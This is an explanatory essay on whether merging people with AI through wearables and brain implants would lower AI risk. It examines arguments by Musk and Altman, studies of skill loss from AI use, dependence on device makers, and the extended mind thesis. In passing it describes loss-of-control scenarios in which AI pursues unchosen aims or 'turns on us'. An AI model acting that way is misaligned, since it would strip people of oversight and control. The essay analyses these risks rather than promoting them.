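# Whether Merging Humans with AI Would Change AI Risk

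## The argument that people should merge with AI

Some technologists and transhumanists argue that people should merge with artificial intelligence (AI), and that merging would protect humanity from it. They mean a link so close that the person and the AI system form one agent. People in Silicon Valley call this "the Merge". In *The Merge* (2026), a cover story for LIFE magazine, Ashlee Vance describes it as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

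People who argue for merging are concerned about AI risk, the chance that advanced AI does grave and lasting harm to humanity. One form of this risk is misuse, in which a government, a company or a small group turns very capable AI against everyone else. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that people did not choose and people can no longer correct or stop them. Loss of control can occur without malice. It is enough that the aims a system acquired in training differ from what people want, and that the system is much more capable than the people who would like to change it. Alignment is researchers' term for making an AI system pursue what its users, or humanity, want.

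Two kinds of device matter to the proposal. A wearable is a connected device worn on the body, such as a watch, earbuds, glasses or a pendant that records speech. The wearer uses it by talking to it, tapping it or looking at it. A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it into commands, stimulates the brain, or does both. A device that can record brain activity has read access, and one that can change that activity has write access.

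Noland Arbaugh, paralyzed from the neck down by a swimming accident, received the first implant from the company Neuralink in January 2024. According to Vance, a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads studded with electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The electrodes pick up signals from nearby neurons, and a computer translates them into cursor movements. By the autumn of 2026, Neuralink had connected such an implant to an AI agent. The user, who has the nerve disease ALS and can neither move nor speak unaided, thinks "Hey, Neuralink" followed by a task, and the AI model Grok takes over the computer and carries it out. The Russian technology site ixbt.com described this prototype, which engineers tested over 72 hours in the user's home, in *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером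 силой мысли* (2026).

Transhumanism is the view that people may, and should, use technology to go beyond human biological limits, such as those on memory, intelligence or lifespan. Its best-known living advocate is probably Ray Kurzweil, who, according to The Nation (2026), believes that humans will soon merge with machines. A transhumanist can want to go beyond these limits for its own sake, without considering AI risk. The safety argument, which holds that staying separate from AI is more dangerous than merging with it, is meant to persuade even people who find merging unappealing.

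### How merger became a safety proposal

Elon Musk had the core of the argument by 2016, the year he founded Neuralink. *Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on the fan-compiled MuskWiki, quotes an interview he gave that year to the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which he called people "currently bandwidth limited". Bandwidth is the amount of information a link carries per second, here between a person and a computer. Musk proposed a faster connection to the cortex and was already calling for AI to be spread among many people. The news site Teslarati reported another early statement, in which he suggested that such a connection "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to keep command of something more intelligent than oneself. The usefulness problem is what people will have to contribute once machines do most jobs better.

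Musk gave his fullest explanation of his reasoning to the blogger Tim Urban, who set it out in 2017 in the Wait But Why essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Two years earlier, Musk had told Urban that humanity should not build superintelligent AI at all. By 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect and that he should help develop superintelligent AI well. He feared both that a small group would monopolize the power of AI and that the AI itself would go rogue.

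Musk's case for merger starts from how slowly people communicate, for example by typing on a phone with two thumbs. At that speed, he argued, any integration with AI will be weak, and the AI will go its own way because people are too slow to talk to. The more separate it is, he said, "the more likely it is to turn on us", since nobody knows how to ensure that separate and vastly more intelligent systems do not optimize for something against humanity's interests. In his view, a fast enough link would remove the separation, and the AI "would be you", much as the thinking and emotional parts of a brain are both you.

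Musk said that all this depended on timing, and that digital superintelligence should not get too far ahead of a merged interface. When Urban objected that even a whole-brain interface would leave human thought vastly slower than a computer, Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem. But he called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in another direction. Although Urban was very sympathetic, he had trouble with the central idea. One night it made sense to him that the AI would be him, but when he tried to explain this to a friend the next day, he again pictured the AI as something he would communicate with.

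Sam Altman, who had co-founded the AI company OpenAI with Musk, came to a similar view in the same year without mentioning bandwidth. In a short blog post, *The Merge*, he wrote that the merge "has already started" and is so gradual that people hardly notice it. As evidence, he said that phones direct what people do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. He described people and AI as already co-evolving, in that AI changes people and people then improve the AI. He thought superhuman AI would come unless humanity destroyed itself first.

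Altman argued that merging would be safer because two species will come into conflict if both want to be the dominant one and only one can be. He thought it would be better to have a single team whose members all care about one another's well-being, and called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". In the other future he saw, humans serve as a "biological bootloader" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

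Altman uses "merge" much more loosely than Musk does. It might mean electrodes in the brain, or it might mean that everyone becomes close friends with a chatbot. Oddly, in all his examples of the merge so far, the machine steers the person. He wrote that he had become extremely addicted to the internet and was angry and unhappy more often than before. By his account, the merge he said had begun by 2017 had not given people more control.

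Musk repeated the argument in 2024, after Neuralink's first two implants, in a conversation recorded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He estimated that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. For an AI that communicates at terabits per second, he said, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". Someone may sincerely want to make a plant happy and still not know how, because the plant conveys so little. He argued that even a well-meaning AI could likewise fail people because they convey too little information, and that a higher human output rate would help to "align collective human will" with it. He thought the rate could rise by three orders of magnitude, perhaps by six or more.

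He told Fridman that Neuralink might help with AI safety, but that he would not call it a panacea or a sure thing. He said the "futuristic cyborg" was about 10 or 15 years away.

The idea of keeping up with AI was still current in 2026. Olson (2026) reports in a Bloomberg column, *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, that Musk planned to step up production of implants that year so that humans could keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build such systems, wanted to put off having children until implants could augment their intelligence. Altman had by then co-founded his own BCI company, Merge Labs, in a personal capacity. When OpenAI announced its investment in January, in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), it said it was investing because BCIs will offer anyone a natural way to interact with AI. The announcement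 doesn't mention AI risk, and it discusses safety only in relation to the devices.

In July 2026 Musk sounded more resigned. He predicted in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that AI would probably exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that humans were unlikely to be in charge in ten, for the same reason that chimpanzees are not in charge now. He said it would be "an exercise in vanity" to suppose that he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself. He hoped instead for an AI with good values that seeks the truth, is curious and cares about humanity. He also wanted rival companies to test one another's most advanced models for a week or two before release. None of these measures involves a link to the brain. In 2024 he had given Fridman a timeline of 10 or 15 years for the cyborg, so his new forecast also puts superior AI several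 years ahead of it, which is the order of events he had warned against in 2017.

Reports of the interview made Musk's estimate of the danger sound firmer than it was. He had earlier put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20%, and IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) says he repeated the figure in July. In the partial transcript published as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), the interviewer brings up the number. Musk answers that the risk is "not zero" and, when she presses him, turns to the eventual heat death of the universe.

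### Safety through identity, speed or distribution

In these statements, Musk moves freely between three different reasons why merging with AI might make people safer. Any one could be right while the other two are wrong.

According to the identity version, AI that is part of us would share our motives, so no separate party could turn against us. This is what Musk meant when he told Urban that the AI "would be you". Strad, a newcomer to the field who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the idea more clearly. If AI were a part of people, its objectives would be tied to theirs more strongly than if someone had merely programmed them in. Strad offers this as an intuition, and wonders in the same post whether a connection to a superintelligence would give a person full control of it. The identity version is a reply to the worry about losing control of AI, because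 merging would remove the separate agent that alignment researchers try to give the right aims.

In the speed version of the argument, people with a fast enough link could keep up with AI even if it remained a separate agent, like a colleague. They could follow what it was doing, step in when necessary, still contribute something, and tell it much more about what they want. Musk's tree analogy and Wang's hopes for his children both fit this version.

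The distribution version of the argument is that merging would spread power among many people. Musk imagined that everyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, producing "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" who would decide about the future together. He told Urban that Superman's powers would not stand out if everyone came from the planet Krypton, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a disaster. Urban added that people who can think with AI can also defend themselves with it, so they would check one another. He also reasoned that no one system could easily get out of hand, because the world's AI would be spread widely and have many different goals. Musk gave the same rationale in Axios' *Elon Musk*, describing Neuralink's long-term aim as "a sort of democratization of intelligence".

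This version of the argument mainly addresses misuse, and the plan always relied on OpenAI as well as Neuralink. OpenAI would publish its discoveries to help thousands of groups build advanced AI at about the same time, so that no single inventor got far ahead. Musk now regards that part of the plan as a failure. He complained to The Economist that OpenAI had become a closed, for-profit company worth $800 billion, and said that founding it had unintentionally sped up AI. The balance of power also may not depend on implants, since billions of people with equally good AI assistants on their phones would check one another too.

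### The identity version in five premises

Only the identity version would make AI safe by virtue of what it is, with no need for anyone to supervise it or hold it in check. Its advocates tend to give it a sentence or two. Reconstructed as a full argument, it has five premises:

1. People already live through connected devices.
2. Closer devices, wearables at first and then BCIs, will make AI part of the person.
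3. The joint being of person and AI will arrive in time, and will be able to compete with AI that stays separate.
4. The joint being will have one will, and that will is the person's.
5. People do not act against their own interests.

The conclusion is that AI joined to people would not turn against them.

Premises 2, 4 and 5 lead directly to the conclusion. If the AI is part of a person, its actions are that person's actions. If the two have one will and it is the person's, the AI does only what the person wills. And if people do not will what is bad for them, the AI will not do it either. The other two premises support the argument in different ways. Premise 1 makes premise 2 easier to believe by presenting merger as the next stage of something familiar. Premise 3 covers AI that nobody has merged with. Without it, the conclusion might be true of every merged system, but people might still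 lose control to an unmerged one.

Premise 1 is the most common starting point. Altman expresses it in his remarks about phones and feeds, and Musk told Fridman that anyone with a phone and a laptop is "already a cyborg". Strad adds that a physical connection doesn't matter, since people with these technologies already differ noticeably from people without them.

For premise 2, the writer Ramez Naam and Urban worked out a series of steps by which a device might become part of someone. At the first step, when a person wants to know a fact, the answer appears as text in their mind's eye. At the next, the person simply knows the answer a moment later. Later, the knowledge comes so quickly that the person cannot tell whether it came from their brain or a distant computer. At the last step, the person understands a whole book as if they had read it. Naam thought all of this was possible given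 enough time, though the last step might take very long or never come. The premise requires that at some point along such a path, the AI stops being something the person consults.

Premise 3 includes both a deadline and a standard of performance. Musk gave the deadline when he said that superintelligence must not get too far ahead of the merged interface. The standard follows from his warning about house cats, because a joint being much slower or weaker than separate AI would be left behind along with everyone else.

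Premise 4 concerns whose aims the joint being has. Musk told Urban that AI linked to the will of a large number of humans would produce outcomes they desire, because the outcomes would be "a function of their will". He suggested to Fridman that humans might serve a superintelligence as a "source of will", supplying the purposes that the machine then works out how to achieve. Urban suggested that a person whose AI disagreed with a plan might experience the disagreement as an argument with themselves, like the one people have when they want to work but also want to put it off.

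Advocates seldom state premise 5, perhaps because it seems obvious. A person's interests are what is good for that person, and the idea is that nobody sets out to harm themselves. But the conclusion is about people in general, so the premise must also cover what people do to one another. Musk does not assume that much. The Superman in his comparison has a will entirely his own, and Musk relies on distribution to guard against him.

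## How far people already depend on connected devices

Premise 1 is that people already live their lives through connected devices. Musk calls phone and laptop owners cyborgs, which makes sense to anyone who has left their phone at home for a day. But people can depend on devices in several ways, and not all of them support the case for merging.

### Use, habit, dependence and compulsion

The weakest form of dependence is ordinary use, where a person picks up a device because it helps but could manage without it. In *AI devices that see, listen and record* (2026), CNN reporter Lisa Eadicicco describes trying three AI wearables over several months. On a trip to Lisbon, she used Meta's smart glasses to photograph a famous monastery and got an answer to a question about it almost instantly, without taking out her phone. Much of the time, though, the devices sat in a backpack or a desk drawer.

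Using a device has become a habit when a person no longer decides to do it. For example, someone who looks at their phone in every elevator may not notice that they do it, and they might lose nothing by stopping.

Dependence means being unable to do something, or to do it as well, without a device. A driver who has followed a phone's directions for years and gets lost in their own city when the battery dies depends on the phone. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical model of AI use, defines dependence in mental work more exactly, as the gap between what a person's tasks demand and what the person can do unaided, when AI makes up the difference. People with such a gap turn out work they could not reproduce, check or correct on their own.

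Compulsion is use that a person cannot easily stop even when they want to, such as the internet addiction that Altman described in 2017. Compulsion and dependence can each occur without the other. A man who scrolls through a social media feed until two in the morning may not need it for anything, and a woman who needs reading glasses feels no urge to put them on when there is nothing to read.

Musk's cyborg remark is about dependence, since it refers to what a phone and a laptop add to a person's abilities. Compulsive device use is a poor basis for arguing that AI is becoming part of people, because someone who struggles to resist a device is treating it as separate from themselves.

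### What people carry and wear in 2026

Among connected devices, people today depend mostly on phones. Wallpaper's *From Meta’s Muse to the Comu Action Pro* lists the camera, wallet, watch, alarm clock, dictaphone, music player, television and book among the things smartphones have absorbed. People who no longer own the separate objects need their phones to do what those objects did. AI wearables are much newer, and far fewer people have them.

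Smart glasses have sold best. Meta makes its glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the owner of Ray-Ban, and they sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, over three times as many as the year before. That brought the total since late 2023 to about 9 million, according to UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* (2026). This is roughly one pair for every 900 people on Earth. The glasses have cameras and microphones, and wearers can ask about whatever is in view. Newer versions include Meta's AI agent, Muse, which can also act on what the camera picks up, such as a list of school supplies. Snap's rival Specs display maps and restaurant recommendations in the lens, according to CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets*.

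Growth in EssilorLuxottica's smart-glasses sales has since slowed, from nearly 100% in the second quarter of 2026 to 20% in the third, Smirnova reported in *EssilorLuxottica bat les attentes au T3 malgré un ralentissement des lunettes connectées*. Lo Nostro noted in *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* that Google planned to launch competing AI glasses by the end of the year.

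Earbuds alter what the wearer hears. In early 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in favor of merging, described wearing Apple's AirPods Pro with no music playing. Their chips sampled the surrounding noise dozens of times a second, softened harsh sounds and filtered out mechanical hums. The essay calls the earbuds a "co-producer of the movie that goes on in my mind". Other companies now sell earbuds that transcribe and translate speech.

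Pendants, pins and clips mostly record conversations. Plaud, whose recorders transcribe and summarize meetings, had more than two million users by mid-2026, according to Android Authority's *Forget basic transcriptions* (2026). Amazon's Bee wristband also gives its wearer advice. Meta's Muse Charm, a keychain-sized device that can take meeting notes or book a flight, went on sale on December 1 for $299, according to Flash.gr's *Meta Muse Charm* (2026).

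These sales figures don't measure how many buyers depend on what they bought. Eadicicco's three devices would count as three users even if they sit in a drawer. Wallpaper's reviewer thought such gadgets had really caught on only with people who had already built AI into their work. Storyboard18's *AI pendants make comeback at CES after early setbacks* cites the analyst Avi Greengart, who expected AI wearables to become a common addition to the smartphone but not to replace it soon.

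Dependence could spread without anyone losing an ability. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in 2025 that people without AI glasses, or some other way to interact with AI, would be at "a pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" compared with colleagues and competitors. Meta sells the glasses, so this is partly a sales pitch, but employers who come to expect AI-assisted output will make tasks harder for everybody. In the terms of *Cognitive Debt*, harder tasks widen the gap between task and ability, just as losing ability would.

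### What people can do once the device is gone

Researchers can test for dependence on a device by taking it away. Psychologists call the underlying behavior cognitive offloading, which means doing something physical, such as writing a note or typing a sum into a calculator, to reduce mental work. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* on "Google effects on memory", about the effects of always having information available. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the evidence that an aid can improve performance and then leave people worse off when it is missing. Sparrow's paper is mainly of historical interest here, because newer experiments test AI itself.

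*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in PNAS in 2025, describes one such experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students were learning mathematics in Turkey and worked in three groups. One group practiced with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and the third had no AI. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades.

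In the preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a plain chatbot called GPT Base improved students' performance during practice by 48%, and GPT Tutor improved it by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than students who had never had AI, while those who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". These students had failed to learn a skill rather than lost one they already had.

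Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in adults after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes. They ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

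| Task | People analyzed | Solved unaided: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers, so more of them may have stayed in the experiment. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand, without AI. The gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

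How people used the AI seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had AI. These groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but participants chose how to use the AI, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

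A less worrying interpretation is that some participants may have put in less effort, because they received the same pay whether or not they answered correctly and one group had just lost very good help. Liu and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving the comparison group a sidebar and then removing it too, but in the second experiment that sidebar held only solutions people had already seen. Nobody retested the participants hours or days later.

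Two other studies suggest that such effects can last. Liu and colleagues cite a randomized trial by André Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse some time later. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, summarizes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve for them, and later remembered less in supervised tests.

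#### Experienced doctors

None of these studies shows that AI can wear away a skill someone has already mastered. The best-known evidence for that comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI for spotting precancerous growths in late 2021. The centers then used the AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The 19 doctors had each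 performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), said the heavier workload might explain the drop. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of a screening program, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. They also found no change in the average number of advanced adenomas, though these were rare. However, the later patients included more men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, so the detection rate should have risen slightly. Deskilling is a reasonable explanation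 for the drop, but one study of 19 doctors can't rule out fatigue.

#### Essay writers

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab, attracted the most attention of these studies but is probably the weakest. The researchers recorded the brain waves of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without help and those who had used no tools used ChatGPT. The researchers reported that the effects partly persisted in the former ChatGPT users, and called the accumulated harm "cognitive debt".

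Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists soon warned against reading too much into so small an experiment. In the published critique *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the design needed about 159 participants, nearly three times as many as it had. They also found that the MIT paper contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. The search engine group quoted as well as the people with no tools, which fits poorly with the theory that handing over more of the work builds up more debt. Weaker connectivity may also reflect a shift of attention or lower motivation. People naturally remember sentences they pasted from a chatbot less well than sentences they wrote, so a lasting change in the brain isn't needed to explain their poorer recall.

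Together, the studies suggest that people who let AI do a task for them often do it worse alone soon afterwards, especially if they were still learning it. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, found that those who had used AI for longer were not necessarily more careful with it. It also raises the possibility of a spiral in which people lose ability through lack of practice and then need AI more, but this is still a hypothesis.

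### Whether the trade is worth it

An advocate of merging can accept all of this without being troubled, because older tools displaced skills too. Calculators reduce people's practice at long division, and writing reduces their need to memorize. Most people seem to think these trades are worthwhile, since hardly anyone gives up writing to train their memory.

*Humanity's Next Leap* makes the stronger claim that writing made whole new kinds of thinking possible, because without a way to keep track of earlier thoughts, people could have made only the simplest deductions. It predicts that AI will do something similar by letting people work at a higher level of abstraction. On this view, testing people without their AI is a bit like testing a mathematician without paper, in that the result is accurate but reflects conditions nobody needs to work under.

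The analogy works best when the tool is always available and the skill it replaces isn't needed for learning other skills. Liu and colleagues argue that fractions are needed in this way. A calculator can handle them, but a student who never understands them will struggle with algebra.

In the Polish centers, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was better than the 22.4% they found without it in the same months but no better than the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. Across 20 randomized trials, the detection rate averaged 8.1 percentage points higher with AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of this difference arose because the doctors in those trials had become worse at working without AI.

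The classroom results also suggest that some of the loss is avoidable. GPT Base and GPT Tutor both ran on GPT-4, but their designers had set them up differently. *Cognitive Debt* does not count AI that serves purely as a tutor or checker as substitution, because the person still does the reasoning. Whether students came out weaker therefore depended largely on a design choice that they did not make.

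### Dependence, direction and the supplier

Premise 1 is true if it means that many people would lose a good deal without their phones. But the identity version also requires the person to direct the joint being, as premise 4 asserts, and dependence is not evidence of that. People depend on airline pilots and the electricity grid, for example, with little or no control over either.

Some forms of dependence make an AI assistant harder to direct, because directing it requires noticing and correcting its mistakes. *Cognitive Debt* defines the gap as reliance on AI for work that a person could not check or correct alone. The more people depend on AI in this way, the less able they are to supervise it.

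A device can also advise its wearer without understanding them correctly. During a board game night, Eadicicco mentioned moving to a new apartment in the fall. The Bee app later displayed a useful reminder to book movers. It also suggested that the move was causing anxiety about "stability" and recommended photographing a "beloved corner" of the old home. Eadicicco felt no such anxiety. The mistake was harmless and easy to spot, since people usually know whether they are worried about moving. Mistakes are much harder to spot when they concern things people have stopped keeping track of themselves.

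People who depend on a connected device also depend on whoever runs the service behind it. The start-up Humane sold a $699 AI pin that could make calls, send messages and answer questions. In February 2025 it announced a sale to the computer maker HP and gave owners ten days' notice that it would disconnect their pins. After that, the pins would do almost nothing except show their battery level, according to Engadget's *All of Humane's AI pins will stop working in 10 days*. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that Humane would delete all remaining customer data and offered refunds only to people still within the 90-day return period. US law is unclear about how long companies must support connected devices, as Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* explains.

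The Limitless pendant comes closer to what advocates of merging have in mind, because it served as a kind of memory, recording the wearer's conversations and turning them into searchable summaries. When Meta bought the company in December 2025, the service ended in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil and several other places. Users there had two weeks to download their records before the company permanently deleted their accounts (Limitless, 2025). Customers elsewhere could keep using the pendant for free, but had to accept a new privacy policy and terms of service (TechInformed, 2025). The company promised them support for "at least another year", a minimum that runs out this month.

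Few people were badly hurt in either case, because few depended on these products and most users presumably also had a phone. A supplier's power over its customers depends on what they would lose by refusing its terms. The owner of a Humane pin stood to lose an expensive gadget, but someone whose own memory or judgment had weakened while they relied on a device would lose much more.

Competition limits this power when customers can switch companies and take their data with them. Plaud's recorders, for example, send recordings to models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, so customers don't have to rely on a single AI developer, though they still rely on Plaud. Meta has tied its device more closely to its assistant. The Muse Charm runs on Meta's own agent, and customers can buy one only by asking that agent to order it.

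## When a device counts as part of a person

Premise 2 is that closer devices will make AI part of the person. This is partly a prediction about technology, but it also assumes some view of what makes something part of a person. Dependence is not enough, since people depend on the electricity grid without it becoming part of them. The view most favorable to merging is the extended mind thesis, which holds that an object outside the skull can be part of a person's mind if it plays the right role.

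### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the thesis in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They listed their names in order of how strongly they believed it, with Clark first.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it is a way of working something out. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work would seem to be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job from outside the head, and excluding it for that reason would assume that thinking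 can't happen outside the head, which is the point in dispute.

Philosophers call the rule behind this argument the parity principle. Under this rule, if something in the outside world does a job for a person, and people would readily call that job thinking if it happened in the person's head, then the job is part of the person's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to beliefs by comparing two people. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this even before she recalled it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also had the belief before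 he looked. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have had a different belief, even if everything inside his head were the same.

However, not everything a person could look up is one of their beliefs. Clark and Chalmers point to three features of Otto's case. The notebook is constantly available, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. He can easily find the information in it. He automatically trusts what he finds, as people usually trust their memories. They add that each entry is there because Otto consciously accepted it in the past, but they are unsure whether belief requires this.

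Clark and Chalmers think that Otto himself, and not just his memory, is best understood as a combination of a body and outside resources, which gives advocates of merging a strong starting point. Their thesis doesn't imply that the notebook is conscious.

The thesis gives much less support to Musk's emphasis on bandwidth. Clark and Chalmers considered the objection that Inga has a much faster link to her memory than Otto has to his notebook. They replied that Lucy, another museum-goer, whose brain has a poor connection to her memory, is slower than Inga but still knows where the museum is. On this account, a link has to be good enough for the person to use the information, and extra speed doesn't make the information any more theirs. How the information arrives doesn't matter much either. In the Terminator films, the robot's memories appear as text in its field of vision, and Clark and Chalmers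 still count them as memories. So the first step on Naam and Urban's path, where an answer appears as text in the mind's eye, might already be enough.

### Whether the notebook is only a tool

The best-known critics of the thesis are the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke that a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Two things are coupled when each continually affects the other. Adams and Aizawa object that something can be coupled to a mind without being part of it. For example, a dancer's steps depend from moment to moment on a partner's, but the partner is not part of the dancer's body.

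Adams and Aizawa also complain in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head* that supporters of the thesis pay too little attention to what makes a process thinking. One proposal is that thoughts have meaning by themselves, whereas ink marks mean something only because people have agreed how to read them. If that is right, Otto's notebook contains no beliefs until he reads it. Adams and Aizawa regard it as a contingent fact that thinking happens inside the head, so they don't rule out a future device that could do it elsewhere.

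Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that the two sides were largely talking past each other and that the objections do not defeat the thesis. On his view, a pencil could be part of a system that thinks without itself thinking, just as a single brain cell is. Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind depends on whether it has a comparable role in a larger system that includes him.

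This answers the joke, but it doesn't show that we should call the larger system Otto's mind. A critic can still say that Otto has a damaged memory and a useful notebook, and can predict just as well where he will walk. Clark and Chalmers think their description is simpler because it explains Otto and Inga in the same way. That is a reason to prefer it, though not an overwhelming one.

The pencil is a poor candidate for being part of a mind because it does so little. A modern AI model can solve the mathematician's problem alone, so it is much easier to believe that the model contributes something like thinking. But the more the model can do alone, the more it resembles a second mind working with the first, like the dancer's partner.

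### People as natural cyborgs

In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark argued that humans have long been cyborgs, even without implants. On this view, human brains are unusually good at incorporating tools, writing and other outside aids into the way they work. *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency*, an article about self-tracking devices, quotes Clark's remark that people use such aids "more than any other creature on the planet".

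If Clark is right, Musk is also right that anyone with a phone and a laptop is already a cyborg, but a medieval clerk with a quill was one too. People who were cyborgs in this sense have fought every war in recorded history, often using maps and written orders, so being one would not by itself keep people safe from AI.

*Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, goes further and calls the merger of humans and AI a "present reality". It argues that language models are made from human thought, and so use human concepts and reflect human values. This is a claim about where AI comes from. Children also come from their parents and learn their language and many of their values, but they can still turn against their parents.

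In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that humans naturally build hybrid thinking systems, and that recognizing this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. He recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", which involves learning when to rely on AI and when to doubt it.

That advice is sensible, but it is in tension with the condition of automatic trust. Someone who examines each answer before accepting it is treating the AI as a separate source, whereas Otto trusts his notebook without checking it. Clark could fairly answer that people also learn to doubt some of their own memories, such as those of names or late-night parties, and the memories are still theirs. Occasional doubt therefore can't disqualify a device. However, people have had a lifetime to learn where their memories are unreliable, while a company can replace an AI model before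 its users have learned where it fails.

### From a notebook to an implant

Clark and Chalmers thought in 1998 that the internet would probably fail several of their conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting. By 2026, many people fit that description. The conditions are matters of degree, so the answers below are rough.

| Device | Constantly available? | Easy to consult? | Trusted automatically? | Contents accepted beforehand? |
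|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, Otto wrote them |
| Map on a phone | Mostly | Yes | Often | Only places the user saved |
| Chatbot | Mostly, with a connection | Yes, once the user has put the question into words | By some users | Rarely |
| AI voice in an earbud | While worn and charged | Yes, and it may speak unprompted | By some users, with little time to check | Rarely |
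| Implant linked to an AI | While the implant and the AI service both work | Potentially very easy | Depends on the user | Rarely |

All five could be available often enough. Clark and Chalmers don't require perfect availability, since Otto showers without his notebook and Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep. An outage at an AI company is more serious, because it affects millions of people at once and none of them can fix it. Clark told New Scientist that people who extend their minds into online services make themselves vulnerable in this way.

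Access is easier with an earbud than with a chatbot, and might be easier still with an implant. This is the strongest point for premise 2. A person who has to take out a phone, type a question and read three paragraphs will often just act on what they already know. Someone who hears the answer as soon as they wonder about it may stop noticing that they asked. A closer device could therefore meet the conditions for more people and more often.

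Many drivers turn left when a phone map directs them to, without considering whether left is correct. The map resembles Otto's notebook more than most chatbots do in how readily people trust it. But the driver accepted none of the map's contents in advance.

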